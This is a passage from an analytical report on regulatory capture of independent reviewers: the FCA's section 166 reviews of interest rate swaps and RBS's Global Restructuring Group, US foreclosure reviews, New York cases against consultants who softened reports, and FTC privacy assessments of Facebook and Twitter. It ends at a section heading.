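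Responsibility for the uneven treatment of consequential loss is harder to assign. Banks often counted a customer's possible losses on a swap against the customer's credit limit without saying so, which could reduce how much more the customer could borrow. The law firm Osborne Clarke, one of the skilled persons, told Swift's team that it had considered whether customers lost money this way. Swift could not tell whether all the other skilled persons had done so. Those who ignored the question may have been careless, but the FCA had never made clear what it expected of them.

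Swift recommended that in future schemes skilled persons, rather than banks, should normally make the first decision on each case. He also wanted an independent appeal for customers and someone to compare results across firms, possibly a "super skilled person". The FCA (2021) accepted the proposals for an appeal and for comparing results. It rejected the proposal that skilled persons make the first decision, arguing that payments could take longer if they had to decide every case instead of checking the process and sampling the results.

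Swift told MPs that he did not "buy the argument". The argument is weak for the original scheme, where the reviewers looked at every case after the bank had done so, but more persuasive for a future scheme in which they check only a sample. However, Swift overstated his case when he said that making skilled persons the decision-makers would remove bias completely. Banks would no longer judge their own conduct, but a bank that appointed and paid the decision-maker would still have some influence over the decision-maker.

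The FCA also maintained that it had been reasonable to exclude larger customers, and it declined to seek more compensation for them. The parliamentary group challenged that refusal in court and lost in March 2025, as Freshfields' *The High Court affirms the FCA’s wide discretion in exercising its powers* (2025) reports.

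## The review of how RBS treated small businesses

In January 2014, while the swaps scheme was still running, the FCA announced an inquiry into how Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) had treated small businesses in financial trouble. This time the FCA chose the reviewer and signed the contract itself. RBS paid for the review but had little control over it, so the case shows what a reviewer may write about a bank in that position.

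### What the bank was accused of

RBS moved struggling business customers to a unit called the Global Restructuring Group (GRG), which had the final say if the rest of the bank disagreed about moving a customer. About 5,900 small and medium-sized businesses entered the unit between 2008 and 2013. GRG told them it would try to restore their businesses to health, but the bank also expected it to make money. Its managers could raise interest rates, charge new fees or withdraw an overdraft, and sometimes took a stake in the customer's business. Its property arm, West Register, bought assets from customers in distress.

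In November 2013 the entrepreneur Lawrence Tomlinson published *Banks' Lending Practices*, which alleged that GRG was wrecking viable businesses for profit. He said that the bank undervalued property and changed loan terms to push borrowers into default, that GRG then charged them heavy fees, and that West Register could buy their property cheaply.

RBS hired the law firm Clifford Chance to examine the main allegation. After Clifford Chance reported in April 2014, RBS's chief executive, Ross McEwan, said that GRG turned round "the vast majority" of the businesses it worked with. He conceded to the Treasury Committee in 2018 that this was not true. Of the small businesses that entered GRG in those six years, at most one in ten had returned to ordinary banking by the end of 2013.

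### The contract and the questions

The FCA's *Final Summary* (2017) reprints the notice it sent RBS in May 2014, which states that the FCA had "directly appointed" the consultancy Promontory Financial Group. In 2015, New York's regulator accused Promontory's American business of softening reports on another bank. The accountancy firm Mazars, now Forvis Mazars, worked as Promontory's subcontractor on the RBS review. RBS had to pay the fees. The FCA's *Freedom of Information* (2017), a reply to a member of the public, confirms that the FCA contracted with Promontory and then recovered the cost from RBS. The bank therefore had no invoice from Promontory to dispute. The FCA refused to disclose the cost, saying this would reveal confidential information about Promontory's business.

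On conflicts of interest, the FCA said only that Promontory had shown it could properly manage any that it had with RBS.

The notice divided the work into two phases. In phase 1, Promontory had to say whether RBS had treated customers inappropriately and, if so, whether this was "widespread" or "systematic", which the notice defined as "an intentional and co-ordinated strategy". If the evidence justified it, the FCA could then order phase 2, which would examine the causes and whether managers had known about or authorised the treatment.

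Promontory and Mazars examined 207 cases. Of these, 178 were a representative sample of GRG's small-business customers, and 29 came from people who had contacted Tomlinson. The papers for a typical case filled about ten binders. The reviewers invited every customer in the sample to take part and met just over half of them. Promontory's managing director, Tony Boorman, estimated that they also met more than 50 GRG staff, but they generally didn't meet people who had left the bank. Alister Jack, an MP on the committee whose own business had clashed with the unit, told Boorman that former staff could have spoken without fear for their jobs. His objection matters most for the allegations of deliberate wrongdoing, because people rarely put such wrongdoing in writing.

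Commercial lending is largely unregulated in Britain, so the reviewers had no rulebook to apply. They judged GRG by the law that did cover it, by RBS's own policies and by what they thought most people would regard as fair. They then put each case into one of four groups:

1. The business was clearly not viable when GRG took it on.
2. The business was potentially viable, and the bank had done nothing inappropriate.
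3. The bank had acted inappropriately, but probably without causing serious financial harm.
4. The bank's inappropriate actions had probably caused "material financial distress".

For the last group, the reviewers had to conclude that the bank had probably added to a business's existing financial strain, and that the extra strain was significant for that business.

### What Promontory found

The reviewers identified inappropriate treatment in 86% of the 207 cases. In the representative sample, 34% of businesses were clearly not viable. Of the rest, 92% had experienced some inappropriate treatment and 16% had probably suffered material financial distress because of it. Among the viable businesses that had gone to Tomlinson, 28% had probably suffered such distress.

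The 16% became the most disputed number in the report. It represents about 19 of the roughly 117 potentially viable businesses in the representative sample. If the sample was random, the true figure could plausibly be between 11% and 24%. If the sample's results held for all 5,900 customers, GRG's conduct would have seriously harmed some 600 businesses.

Promontory upheld much of what Tomlinson had said about how GRG treated its customers, but not his claim that GRG set out to ruin them.

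| Tomlinson's allegation | What Promontory found |
|---|---|
| GRG existed to make a profit, not to rescue businesses | The bank's financial interest came first, and GRG neglected rescue |
| GRG raised fees and interest without justification | Faults in pricing in 57% of cases, often with no recorded reason |
| GRG valued property unfairly | Faults in 27% of cases, including valuations based on too little work |
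| RBS engineered defaults to move customers into GRG | RBS did not set out to do this; almost all the customers already showed clear signs of difficulty |
| GRG picked customers for their value to the bank | No widespread practice; Boorman recalled two cases that caused concern |
| West Register profited from customers' distress | GRG handled the conflict of interest badly, but the reviewers found no plan to buy property before a customer's transfer |

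Boorman told MPs that the reviewers had probably found more customers harmed by a late transfer to GRG than by an early one. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that GRG sought out healthy businesses.

The most damaging document was a 2009 memo known by its phrase "just hit budget". In it, a manager advised colleagues to avoid round numbers when charging customers, because a fee of £5,300 looks more considered than one of £5,000. The committee heard that the same internal guidance included the line "Sometimes you just need to let customers hang themselves". The memo had reached one or perhaps two regional offices, so it doesn't prove that the whole unit worked this way. Promontory included it because other files contained similar remarks.

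Promontory also called five kinds of mistreatment systematic, including neglecting rescue options and focusing unduly on raising prices. It reasoned that the bank must have intended any inevitable and foreseeable harm that it did nothing to prevent. RBS replied that this was not what the notice meant by "systematic". The objection has some force, because managers can ignore a foreseeable harm without having a strategy to cause it.

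### How the bank responded to the draft

Promontory delivered a draft in April 2016, and RBS commented on it at length. Boorman told the Treasury Committee that the bank asked for more than factual corrections, but that Promontory accepted only the factual ones. Promontory sent the final report to the FCA that September.

RBS never accepted the main findings. McEwan told MPs in 2018 that he still disagreed that GRG had caused material financial distress to any business. The bank argued, among other things, that Promontory had counted fees that GRG proposed but never collected. Boorman answered that a customer threatened with a huge charge may take drastic steps to avoid it. This is a good answer in principle, but he admitted that the reviewers could not always document the harm as an accountant would. Clear causal links were rare, according to the report. RBS had a fairer complaint about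 the allegations of rude or aggressive staff. It said it had been unable to investigate them, and the notice did bar Promontory from identifying customers to the bank without their consent.

The GRG review is good evidence that payment alone need not stop a reviewer from severely criticising the company that pays it. But RBS lacked most of the usual ways to influence a reviewer. It had not appointed Promontory, it could not withhold the fee, and the FCA saw each draft before the bank did. MPs and journalists were also following the inquiry, so softening the report would have been unusually risky for Promontory. Few section 166 reviews attract such attention, and in most of them the firm proposes the reviewer and signs the contract. The GRG review is therefore weak evidence about those more common reviews.

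RBS kept control of its records. It supplied about 1.5 million pages and 270,000 emails, and its own staff found the "just hit budget" memo and handed it over. Boorman acknowledged these efforts but called the bank's general approach "unduly defensive" and said this had slowed the work.

### The argument over publication

In November 2016 the FCA published a short summary of the findings. The same day, RBS announced that it would refund complex fees automatically and set up a complaints process, with a retired High Court judge to hear appeals. A year later, with the full report still unpublished, RBS had offered more than £115 million in refunds and expected the two measures to cost about £400 million in total.

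Under the complaints process, RBS made the first decision on each complaint, and customers could not appeal to the judge over consequential losses. By January 2018, RBS had received about 1,000 complaints. Only 14 had gone to appeal, and the judge had upheld two.

The BBC obtained a leaked copy of the full report in August 2017. Nicky Morgan, who chaired the Treasury Committee, argued that the report was now in unknown hands and that the balance had "tipped firmly in favour of full publication", according to IBTimes UK's *MPs want leaked RBS report to be published immediately*. The FCA refused to publish it, but let a legal adviser to the committee check a longer summary against the original. That summary left out Promontory's conclusions about what managers knew or should have known.

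In February 2018 the committee used its power to demand documents, and the FCA handed over the report. On 20 February the committee published it under parliamentary privilege, which protects Parliament's publications from legal action. Morgan wanted everyone to have access to an authentic copy (Scottish Financial Review, *RBS small business scandal report published*, 2018).

The FCA had serious reasons for refusing to publish the report. Under section 348 of the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000*, it is a crime for the FCA to disclose confidential information without the consent of the people who supplied it and the people it concerns. The FCA's *RBS Global Restructuring Group (GRG): skilled persons' report* (2018), a letter to Morgan, adds that anyone whom a report criticises must have a fair chance to respond before publication. Promontory had commented on managers' knowledge in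 phase 1, although the notice left that question mainly to phase 2. Promontory had also not worked out which manager was responsible for what. Publication could expose recognisable people to accusations that nobody had put to them. An outside barrister also advised the FCA's board that publishing carried "an unacceptable risk" of a successful legal challenge, according to The Independent's *FCA declined to publish report on RBS unit's treatment of small businesses*.

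In its freedom of information reply, the FCA argued that firms will be less open with a skilled person if they expect the report to become public. This is plausible, and it applies to every section 166 review. The GRG case is a poor test of it because RBS was warned in the notice, from the start, that the report might be published.

Fairness to individuals is the stronger argument against publication, but it mostly concerns when to consult them. The FCA had told Promontory to write a report that it could publish, with confidential material in a separate annex. Promontory thought it had broadly done so and wanted the report published with redactions. Leasing Life reported that the FCA did not ask the people identified in the report for their consent because it expected this to be slow and complicated. The committee published the report seventeen months after the final version was produced.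 If the FCA had planned for publication while Promontory was still drafting, it could have invited responses then and removed whatever it could not fairly print.

### Why the FCA punished nobody

Boorman told MPs that the evidence met the conditions for phase 2. The FCA opened its own enforcement investigation instead. This was defensible, since its investigators could compel senior people to answer questions and a consultant is poorly placed to decide who deserves punishment. But it meant that the regulator, rather than an outside reviewer, would decide how much managers had known.

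In July 2018, five months after the full report became public, the FCA announced that it would take no action. Its reasons appear in the FCA's *Report on the Financial Conduct Authority's further investigative steps* (2019). Section 166 had let it order a review of unregulated lending, but its powers to punish were much narrower:

- **Fair treatment:** the FCA's rule that firms must treat customers fairly did not cover commercial lending.
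- **Management and control:** this rule could reach unregulated business, but only where the conduct threatened the bank's own soundness or confidence in the financial system. The FCA had used it against six banks over currency trading, but judged that GRG's effects were not widespread enough.
- **Individual conduct:** the rules for approved managers applied only to a firm's regulated activities.
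- **Bans:** the FCA could bar unfit people from the industry, even for unregulated conduct. It found no evidence of dishonesty or lack of integrity, and thought that a case based on incompetence would fail without clear standards to measure managers against.

The FCA had some power to act, because its rules on handling complaints covered GRG's smallest customers. Promontory had found systematic failings in how the unit dealt with complaints, but the FCA decided not to act on these failings because they were not the main harm.

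The FCA also found no evidence that senior managers had sought to treat customers unfairly. This can be consistent with Promontory's finding of systematic mistreatment, because Promontory inferred intention from foreseeable results, while the FCA looked for evidence that unfair treatment was the aim. The MP Kevin Hollinrake said that the FCA had "manifestly failed" to establish the root causes of the failures and whether management had known of or authorised them, according to Scottish Financial News' *FCA final report on RBS GRG branded "complete whitewash"*.

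Publication gave customers and MPs the full findings, but it could not create rules retroactively for the period when GRG was operating. When the FCA announced the review, it had already noted that commercial lending was not a regulated activity. The report still led to changes inside the bank, and RBS's chief executive formally confirmed to the FCA that the bank had carried out the recommendations that applied to it.

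Under rules introduced in 2016, the FCA can in some cases fine senior managers for how they run unregulated parts of a bank. The Treasury Committee wanted Parliament to go further and let the FCA regulate commercial lending. According to Financial Reporter's *MPs slam FCA's 'whitewash' final report into RBS GRG scandal*, the government saw no case for this.

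## Consultants approved by American bank regulators

American bank regulators normally tell the bank to hire a consultant, subject to their approval. The FCA does much the same in most section 166 reviews, though it hired RBS's reviewer itself. The largest review of this kind, the Independent Foreclosure Review of 2011 to 2013, covered millions of borrowers, and regulators ended most of it before the consultants had finished. Three New York cases were far smaller but are better evidence about capture, because investigators obtained the consultants' drafts and emails.

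### The Independent Foreclosure Review

Mortgage servicers collect payments on home loans and foreclose on borrowers who fall behind. In September 2010, allegations emerged that people working for several servicers were signing foreclosure papers without checking them. Federal regulators inspected 14 of the largest servicers and in April 2011 issued all of them consent orders, which are settlements that a regulator can enforce. The main regulators were the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Reserve. Each servicer had to hire a consultant to find borrowers who had lost money through foreclosure errors in 2009 and 2010, and then had to compensate those borrowers.

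The servicers proposed the consultants, and the regulators checked the consultants' independence and approved their contracts, according to *Foreclosure Review* (2013), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal agencies for Congress. The OCC dismissed one consultant in May 2012 over concerns about its independence, which suggests the OCC's original check had missed something.

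About 4.3 million borrowers were eligible for a review. By the end of 2012, they had made more than 510,000 requests, and the consultants had selected roughly 300,000 more files themselves. A single file could run to more than 2,000 pages and take 50 hours to review. Each consultant wrote its own lists of mostly yes-or-no questions for reviewers to answer. One list had about 2,600 questions and another had 16,000.

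By November 2012 the servicers had paid the consultants $1.9 billion, and no borrower had received any compensation, according to *OCC Established Standards for and Provides Oversight of Banks' Use of Independent Consultants* (2017), an audit by the US Treasury's Office of Inspector General. An OCC official thought the work would last into 2014.

In January 2013 the regulators ended the review at 11 of the 14 servicers. In exchange, these servicers agreed to provide almost $8.8 billion: about $3.4 billion in cash and the rest in help with avoiding foreclosure, such as easier loan terms. The cash was for nearly 4 million borrowers, an average of about $850 each. Servicers categorized borrowers by loan characteristics, and nobody had to establish whether a particular borrower had been harmed, so the consultants' findings had little effect on who received what. Most of the remaining reviews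 ended later in 2013, as JD Supra reported.

The regulators said that in deciding to stop the reviews, they considered the delay to borrowers, the cost of the reviews and the total that borrowers would receive. HuffPost's *GAO Foreclosure Report Finds Bank Regulators Failed To Provide 'Key Oversight'* suggested another likely reason, that the reviews were too flawed to be reliable. GAO did not assess the decision, but the problems it found make it doubtful that another year of work would have produced consistent results.

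### Unclear instructions and few checks

The regulators issued 29 joint pieces of guidance between May 2011 and October 2012, while the work was under way. Consultants told GAO that each change could mean writing new questions, retraining staff and reviewing files again. Some important terms stayed vague. For example, consultants used different benchmarks to decide whether a servicer's fees were "reasonable and customary". For four of the 13 categories of harm, they had to work out compensation case by case. Their law firms often disagreed about what foreclosure law required.

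In most categories of loan, consultants could check a sample of files and look further if they found enough errors. The regulators told them to aim for a precision of 3% and a confidence level of 95%, but did not say what error rate to expect, although this also affects how many files a consultant needs to check.

Eight of the 14 reviews used an expected error rate of zero, which allowed samples of about 100 files. If 3% of the files in a category contained errors, a random sample of 100 would have only about a 5% chance of containing none (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). A sample without errors was therefore good evidence that the true rate was below 3%. Other reviews used expected error rates of 3% or 10%, and some used samples of about 370.

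These choices also affected when a consultant would look further. GAO compared one consultant that would look further after a single error with another that would wait for five. If 1% of the files in a category contain errors, a consultant that checks 100 files and acts on a single error will look further 63% of the time. One that checks 370 files and waits for five errors will look further 31% of the time. A borrower's chance of compensation could therefore depend on which consultant the servicer had hired. OCC staff conceded that they had missed some aspects of the sampling plans when they approved them.

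The regulators also had little chance of noticing such differences later. They held weekly calls with the consultants and visited each of them, but the consultants' weekly reports counted files without listing the kinds of error in them. Officials read some of the consultants' questions but did not compare them across reviews. The Treasury inspector general's report *Improvement Needed in OCC's Oversight of Foreclosure Related Consent Orders* found that the OCC had not done comprehensive direct testing of individual reviews.

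GAO suggested a cheaper test. A random sample of all of a servicer's eligible borrowers would have produced an estimate of how many had suffered harm. If the estimate was 20,000 and the consultant had found 5,000, the regulator would know the consultant had more to do. Most consultants drew a sample of this general kind, but the regulators had not required it or planned to use it this way.

The Hill's *GAO finds shortcomings in foreclosure review process, criticizes regulators* quotes Maxine Waters, the senior Democrat on the House Financial Services Committee, on the "supposedly independent consultants hired by the servicers". GAO did not find that consultants had favoured the servicers, but the review's design would have made favouritism hard to detect. Regulators could not reliably tell whether a low error count came from a careful servicer, a small sample or a lenient consultant.

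The servicers chose the candidates and controlled the payments and records. The regulators controlled the scope but left much of the detail to the consultants. If the consultants charged for their time, as consultancies usually do, they also had a reason to prolong the work, which would have cost the servicers more money.

The review was also unusually large. Stipano (2013), an OCC official, told a Senate subcommittee that it differed substantially from the agency's ordinary use of consultants. Its failures are therefore better evidence about mass compensation schemes, like the British one for interest rate swaps, than about reports on single firms.

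### Three softened reports in New York

Between 2013 and 2015 the New York State Department of Financial Services (DFS), which supervises banks licensed in the state, took action against three consultancies over reports on foreign banks. The resulting suspensions covered only new work that needed the department's approval.

| Consultant and bank | Why the bank hired the consultant | Period of the work | Payment to New York | Suspension |
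|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte, Standard Chartered | Regulators required an independent consultant | 2004–05 | $10m | 12 months |
| PwC, Bank of Tokyo-Mitsubishi | The bank was investigating itself | 2007–08 | $25m | 24 months |
| Promontory, Standard Chartered | The bank was reporting its own breaches of sanctions | 2010–11 | $15m | 6 months |

The Deloitte case is the closest to a section 166 review. In 2004 Standard Chartered signed an agreement with New York's bank regulator and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York over weaknesses in its compliance. The agreement required the bank to hire an independent consultant, and it hired Deloitte's financial advisory business, according to New Security Law's *Consulting Work at New York Financial Institutions* (2013). International Accounting Bulletin reported that Deloitte later removed a recommendation from its report, mainly because the bank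 objected. Deloitte also gave Standard Chartered confidential information about other banks that were Deloitte clients, according to the Washington Examiner's *NY regulators fault Deloitte's bank consulting* (2013).

The accusations against Deloitte were public by 2012, when DFS brought a case against Standard Chartered after reading more than 30,000 pages of documents, including the bank's internal emails. Deloitte called the accusations "unsupported by the facts", according to PYMNTS's *Deloitte Faces $10 Million Fine, One-Year Ban*. When Deloitte settled, it stressed that investigators had found no evidence that the firm knew of, helped with or concealed any crime by the bank. Deloitte was answering a more serious accusation than the one about the report. Although regulators had ordered the review, the bank was still able to get a recommendation removed from the draft.

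PwC's change was more drastic. Bank of Tokyo-Mitsubishi chose and paid the firm to count its payments involving countries under American sanctions, such as Iran and Sudan, so that the bank could report them to regulators. According to Zagaris (2016), a lawyer who compared the three New York cases, PwC discovered in May 2008, with a month of the work left, that the bank had told staff to remove details from payment messages that would have set off sanctions alerts. Weeks earlier, the bank had told regulators it had no such policy.

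PwC warned in its draft that it would have investigated more deeply if it had known about the instructions from the start. The bank asked PwC to remove the warning, and PwC replaced it with a statement that the instructions would not have affected the completeness of the data. In an earlier version, PwC had attributed that view to the bank, according to Business Standard. At the bank's request, PwC also deleted the English translation of the instructions and most of its discussion of them.

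DFS fined the bank $250 million in June 2013 over the payments. The bank paid a further $315 million in November 2014, after DFS established that bank staff had pressured PwC, according to DW's *Bank of Tokyo Mitsubishi fine* (2014). PwC said that its report was "detailed" and had "disclosed the relevant facts", and that the matter concerned a single job more than six years old. DFS did not accuse PwC of breaking the law. But PwC's defence is weak, because a reader of the final report would have believed the opposite of what PwC had first written about the data.

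### What counts as softening

Promontory, the consultancy that later wrote the severe report on RBS, had a better defence. Standard Chartered's lawyers hired it in April 2010 to identify past transactions that might have broken sanctions. It earned $54.5 million from this project and $12.4 million from other work for the bank between 2007 and 2014. DFS investigated for two years and took sworn testimony from seven current and former employees. In August 2015 it published a report listing changes that Promontory had made to its own drafts.

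Several of these changes came from the bank's lawyers. A statement that certain transactions "should be called to the attention of the authorities" was softened to say that they might interest the authorities. The lawyers also had Promontory replace the label "potential violations" for one group with a long phrase that sounded much less alarming. Promontory made other changes unprompted. One of its managing directors changed the heading "New Potential Violations" to "Highlights of Changes". Courthouse News' *NY Slams Consultant Over Chartered Scandal* reports that a senior analyst suggested retitling a table of "missed terms" with something about geographic references "or something equally as sterile". Another email described the most important aim as finishing the project "without jeopardizing our relationship" with the bank.

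Promontory replied that DFS had taken a handful of emails out of context. It had reviewed about 131,000 transactions worth more than $590 billion, and the department's investigation had identified "no substantive errors". Compass Lexecon's *NY State Department of Financial Services Investigation of Promontory Financial Group* (2015) names the academic Daniel Fischel as an expert hired for the case. Fischel argued that consultants commonly discuss their work with clients and that these discussions can improve the work.

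Fischel's general point is right, and some of the new wording may have been more accurate, since a transaction that mentions Iran is not necessarily illegal. But Promontory also left out timelines that would have shown violations increasing. That omission is harder to defend as a matter of wording, because a regulator would want to know about the increase.

Promontory's defence also shows a limit of back-checks. Repeating its count of transactions might well have produced the same figures, because the softening was in the headings, descriptions and omissions. DFS could identify it only by comparing drafts and reading emails, so a regulator that wants to catch this kind of capture needs the drafts as well as a second look at the data.

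The three cases can't show how often consultants soften their reports, since DFS pursued them because it suspected something was wrong. Two of them also began as the banks' own investigations, in which the bank picked the consultant, set its task, paid it, supplied the records and commented on the drafts, and no regulator had removed any of these powers. The cases are strong evidence of what a firm can do with all of these powers, but weaker evidence about a reviewer whom a regulator has approved.

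### New York's hold over the consultants

DFS did not license consultants, so it could not take away their right to practise. It relied instead on a provision of New York banking law about confidential supervisory information, the material that a regulator produces or collects when it examines a bank. Consultants who help banks respond to a regulator often need this material, and they can see it only with DFS's permission. By refusing permission, DFS could shut a consultancy out of much of the later work on troubled banks in the state.

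In the fee-and-penalty model, the power to ban a consultancy probably matters more than the fines. Promontory's $15 million payment was slightly more than all its revenue from other work for Standard Chartered. But if such conduct came to light one time in five, the payment would average only $3 million per instance. A banned consultancy can lose business with many banks at once, and it may lose more from a public finding that it lacked independence.

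The consultants also had their fees for years before New York penalized them. The state settled with Deloitte about eight years after the firm's work, with PwC after about six and with Promontory after about four. People who stand to gain from a lenient report may have changed employers by the time a regulator imposes a penalty. At PwC, the director whose emails showed concern for the client's satisfaction had since become a partner.

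New York's authority was also open to question. Promontory first threatened to challenge the New York State Department of Financial Services (DFS) in court, then settled two weeks after the report came out. In the settlement agreement, DFS's *In the Matter of Promontory Financial Group, LLC*, Promontory accepted that some of its actions had not met the department's "current requirements" for consultants. It did not admit wrongdoing, and its lawyer insisted on leaving out any admission that it lacked independence. Zagaris thought the settlement suited both sides, since it spared DFS a dispute over its power to make findings about a company it did not regulate.

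Benjamin Lawsky, who had led DFS during most of the investigation, had left to start his own consulting firm. Promontory's lawyer also objected that action against Promontory would benefit Lawsky's firm. A regulator that can exclude consultants from a market should not employ officials who may soon compete with them, though this objection does not show that the findings were wrong.

### Recording who asked for what

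DFS intended the terms of its Deloitte settlement as a model for other consultants. They left the bank to choose and pay the consultant and tried to make its influence visible. The consultant had to:

- disclose its work for the bank over the previous three years;
- tell DFS about disagreements with the bank over anything important;
- name the bank staff who had commented on drafts, as The Irish Times' *Deloitte agrees to one-year suspension* reported;
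- keep a record of recommendations that the bank did not carry out.

The department also planned to meet the consultant at least monthly. Its settlement with Promontory added a requirement that the consultancy document every change it makes to a report at the suggestion of a client or the client's lawyers.

This rule would have exposed what happened at PwC. It is also more practical than the FCA's main approach, a right to demand drafts, because the regulator can read a list of changes without comparing whole documents. However, a consultant who already knows what the bank wants will choose the "sterile" heading without being asked, which leaves no comment to record.

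The OCC issued its own standards in November 2013, after senators criticised both the foreclosure review and the practice of letting banks pick their consultants. The standards, *Use and Review of Independent Consultants in Enforcement Actions* (2013), apply when the OCC orders a bank to hire a consultant because of serious lawbreaking, fraud or harm to consumers. They do not cover consultants who help a bank fix ordinary operational problems.

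The bank proposes the consultant, but the OCC must state in writing that it has no objection. The OCC disqualifies a consultant that has already reviewed the same transactions or assessed the policies at issue. It also considers the consultant's work for the bank over at least the previous three years, personal ties to the bank's directors, and the share of the consultant's revenue that comes from the bank. Considering revenue share fits DeAngelo's argument that having other clients discourages an auditor from being lenient.

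Under the contract, the OCC can see working papers and drafts, meet the consultant privately, approve changes to the work plan and order the bank to end the engagement. The consultant may consider the bank's views but must reach its own conclusions. The contract must ensure that the OCC hears immediately about important disagreements the bank and the consultant cannot resolve.

Under that last term, if a consultant gives in, as PwC did, the OCC need not hear about the disagreement. New York's rule on documenting changes closes this gap. The guidance also doesn't stop the bank from hiring the consultant again after the report, and neither do the FCA's rules.

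### How the guidance has worked

The Treasury's inspector general later examined how the OCC had applied its guidance and found only five enforcement actions between November 2013 and April 2015 that the guidance covered. In four, OCC staff had evidence of continuing oversight, such as status meetings or reviews of the consultant's papers. In the fifth, the consultant reported once a year and officials examined each report the following month, which the inspector general considered reasonable.

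The audit found one clear breach, in which a supervisory office approved a consultant's independence and qualifications without the required review by a deputy comptroller, a senior official. The OCC decided to allow no exceptions to that requirement and reminded its offices of it in January 2017.

The guidance was still on the OCC's website in July 2026. A notice added in March 2025 states that the agency no longer examines banks for reputation risk, but the tests of a consultant's independence remain in place. It is less clear whether those tests have made consultants' reports more candid. The inspector general checked whether officials had followed the procedures but did not repeat any of the consultants' work.

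## Privacy assessors at Facebook and Twitter

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, has used outside reviewers to check on technology companies that misled people about privacy. As in American bank reviews, the company hires and pays the reviewer, subject to the regulator's approval. But the FTC's reviews can take place every two years for twenty years, and they cover software that the company may change every day.

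### How the orders work

When the FTC accuses a company of deceiving its users, the company often settles by accepting an order. The order forbids further deception and makes the company run a privacy programme, made up of the staff, policies and technical safeguards that protect users' information. An outside professional, called an assessor, reports on the programme. The order also gives the FTC a stronger threat, because a company can face civil penalties for breaking it. A company almost never pays for a first deception about privacy if users lost no money directly.

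FTC officials expected the assessments to be thorough. Gray (2018), in *Understanding and Improving Privacy "Audits" under FTC Orders*, quotes the head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau at the time as saying that auditors would make sure Google and Facebook kept the commitments in their privacy policies. Another official thought one audit could take six months and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Gray, who had worked at the FTC, found the published assessments "woefully inadequate". Google's assessment covered seven points, such as whether the company had a written privacy programme and employees working on it.

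### What PwC checked at Facebook

Facebook accepted its order after the FTC alleged that the company had told users they could keep information private and then repeatedly let others see it. The order, issued in 2012, required an assessment within 180 days and then every two years for 20 years, according to *Facebook's 2011 FTC Consent Order*, a summary by the privacy group EPIC. Facebook chose PwC as its assessor.

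In 2017 PwC reported that Facebook's privacy controls "were operating with sufficient effectiveness" to protect users. EPIC (2018), which obtained a redacted copy of the report, pointed out that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had by then harvested the data of 87 million Facebook users. The report covered the period in which the consultancy gained access to the data, according to The Star's *PwC had cleared Facebook's privacy practices in leak period* (2018). 9to5Mac's *PwC audit gave Facebook’s privacy protections a pass* reports that Facebook already knew about the problem when PwC cleared it.

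PwC used a kind of review called an attestation. Managers write statements, called management assertions, about what their privacy programme does, and the assessor looks for evidence that they are true. An attestation is a poor way to find a problem that managers have missed, and Gray notes that the FTC's privacy cases usually begin with something the company overlooked or did not properly disclose.

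The company could also choose the standard it was assessed against and change it the next time, as Facebook did, according to MLex's *FTC-mandated privacy assessments fall short of expectations*. A security expert quoted by Gray compared a similar certificate to a high jump over a bar that the athlete has designed. IAPP's *Can FTC consent orders police privacy* reports that PwC appeared to concede to The New York Times that companies could in effect set their own terms.

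PwC needed only a "reasonable basis" for its conclusions, so a written policy was often enough evidence. To illustrate this weakness, Gray compares a reviewer who confirms that the company has a policy requiring strong passwords with a more demanding one who tries to set a weak password to see whether the system refuses it.

The control that mattered in the Cambridge Analytica case was Facebook's ability to stop outsiders from misusing data they had obtained through its platform. Testing it would have meant following some of that data after it left Facebook. Gray found no sign in the published assessments that Google or Facebook had mapped where personal data went, inside or outside the company. Without such a map, an assessor could confirm that outsiders had agreed to Facebook's rules but could hardly tell whether they obeyed them. The published copies are heavily redacted, so PwC may have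 tested more than the public can see, but any such tests did not change its conclusion.

The method favoured Facebook because the company chose the criteria, which gave it much of the power over scope that the FCA keeps in a section 166 review. Accountancy firms also had little reason to insist on a stricter method. Hoofnagle's *Assessing the FTC's Privacy Assessments* describes the work as a lucrative and growing business. This doesn't prove that PwC softened its findings to please Facebook, since an assessor with no hope of later work could have reached the same conclusion by the same method.

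A weak assessment can also protect the company. In a 2015 case against LifeLock, which sold protection against identity theft, a dissenting FTC commissioner argued that the agency should not fault data security that an outside assessor had approved. The FTC could still demand the documents behind an assessment, and in a 2017 case against the rewards company Upromise, the government alleged that the company's assessments were "impermissibly narrow in scope".

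### The tougher order of 2019

In July 2019 the government alleged that Facebook had broken the 2012 order. The FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* lists three alleged violations: Facebook misrepresented how far users could control their privacy, misrepresented what information it made available to outsiders, and failed to maintain a reasonable privacy programme, which PwC had been checking. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion and accept a stricter order.

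The new order addressed the weaknesses of the attestations. The FTC (2019) announced that assessors would have to do their own fact-gathering, sampling and testing, and could not rely primarily on what managers told them. The FTC already had a say in approving the assessor, and it could now remove one too. Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had to certify every quarter that the company was complying, and a false certification carried criminal penalties.

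Facebook still hired and paid the assessor. In the fee-and-penalty model, the power to remove the assessor raises the penalty for leniency, because an assessor that pleases Facebook can still lose the job. Some evidence suggests that the new terms produced more critical reports. In May 2023 the FTC proposed further restrictions on the company, by then called Meta, and cited gaps and weaknesses that the assessor had found. But after Cambridge Analytica, any assessor of Facebook would have had good reason to be careful, whatever the order required.

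### Ernst & Young's withdrawal from Twitter

Twitter accepted its first FTC order in 2011. In 2022 the government alleged that Twitter had collected phone numbers and email addresses for security without telling users it also used this information to target advertisements. Twitter paid $150 million and accepted a new order with the same limit on relying on managers' assertions. The assessor had to identify gaps in the privacy and security programme and explain why its evidence was sufficient.

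Twitter hired the accountancy firm Ernst & Young (EY) in July 2022, with the FTC's approval. Elon Musk bought the company that October and cut about half of its staff within days. The chief privacy officer and the chief information security officer resigned. They later testified that nobody was responsible for about 37% of the privacy controls or about half of the information security controls, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Opposition to X Corp.’s Motion for Protective Order* (2023).

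EY planned to start work at Twitter in January 2023. In December 2022 Twitter said it did not have the staff to help, and EY's main contact there changed six times in two months. In February Twitter offered a start date of 15 March, although the assessment was due by 25 July. EY also needed a manager to sign a letter confirming that Twitter had described its programme truthfully, but doubted that anyone there could. EY resigned on 27 February.

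The company had become too disorganised for EY to review. This was not capture in the usual sense, because EY had no findings to soften. An assessor must not rely mainly on managers' word, but it still needs people who can explain how the systems work.

### Did the FTC press for a result?

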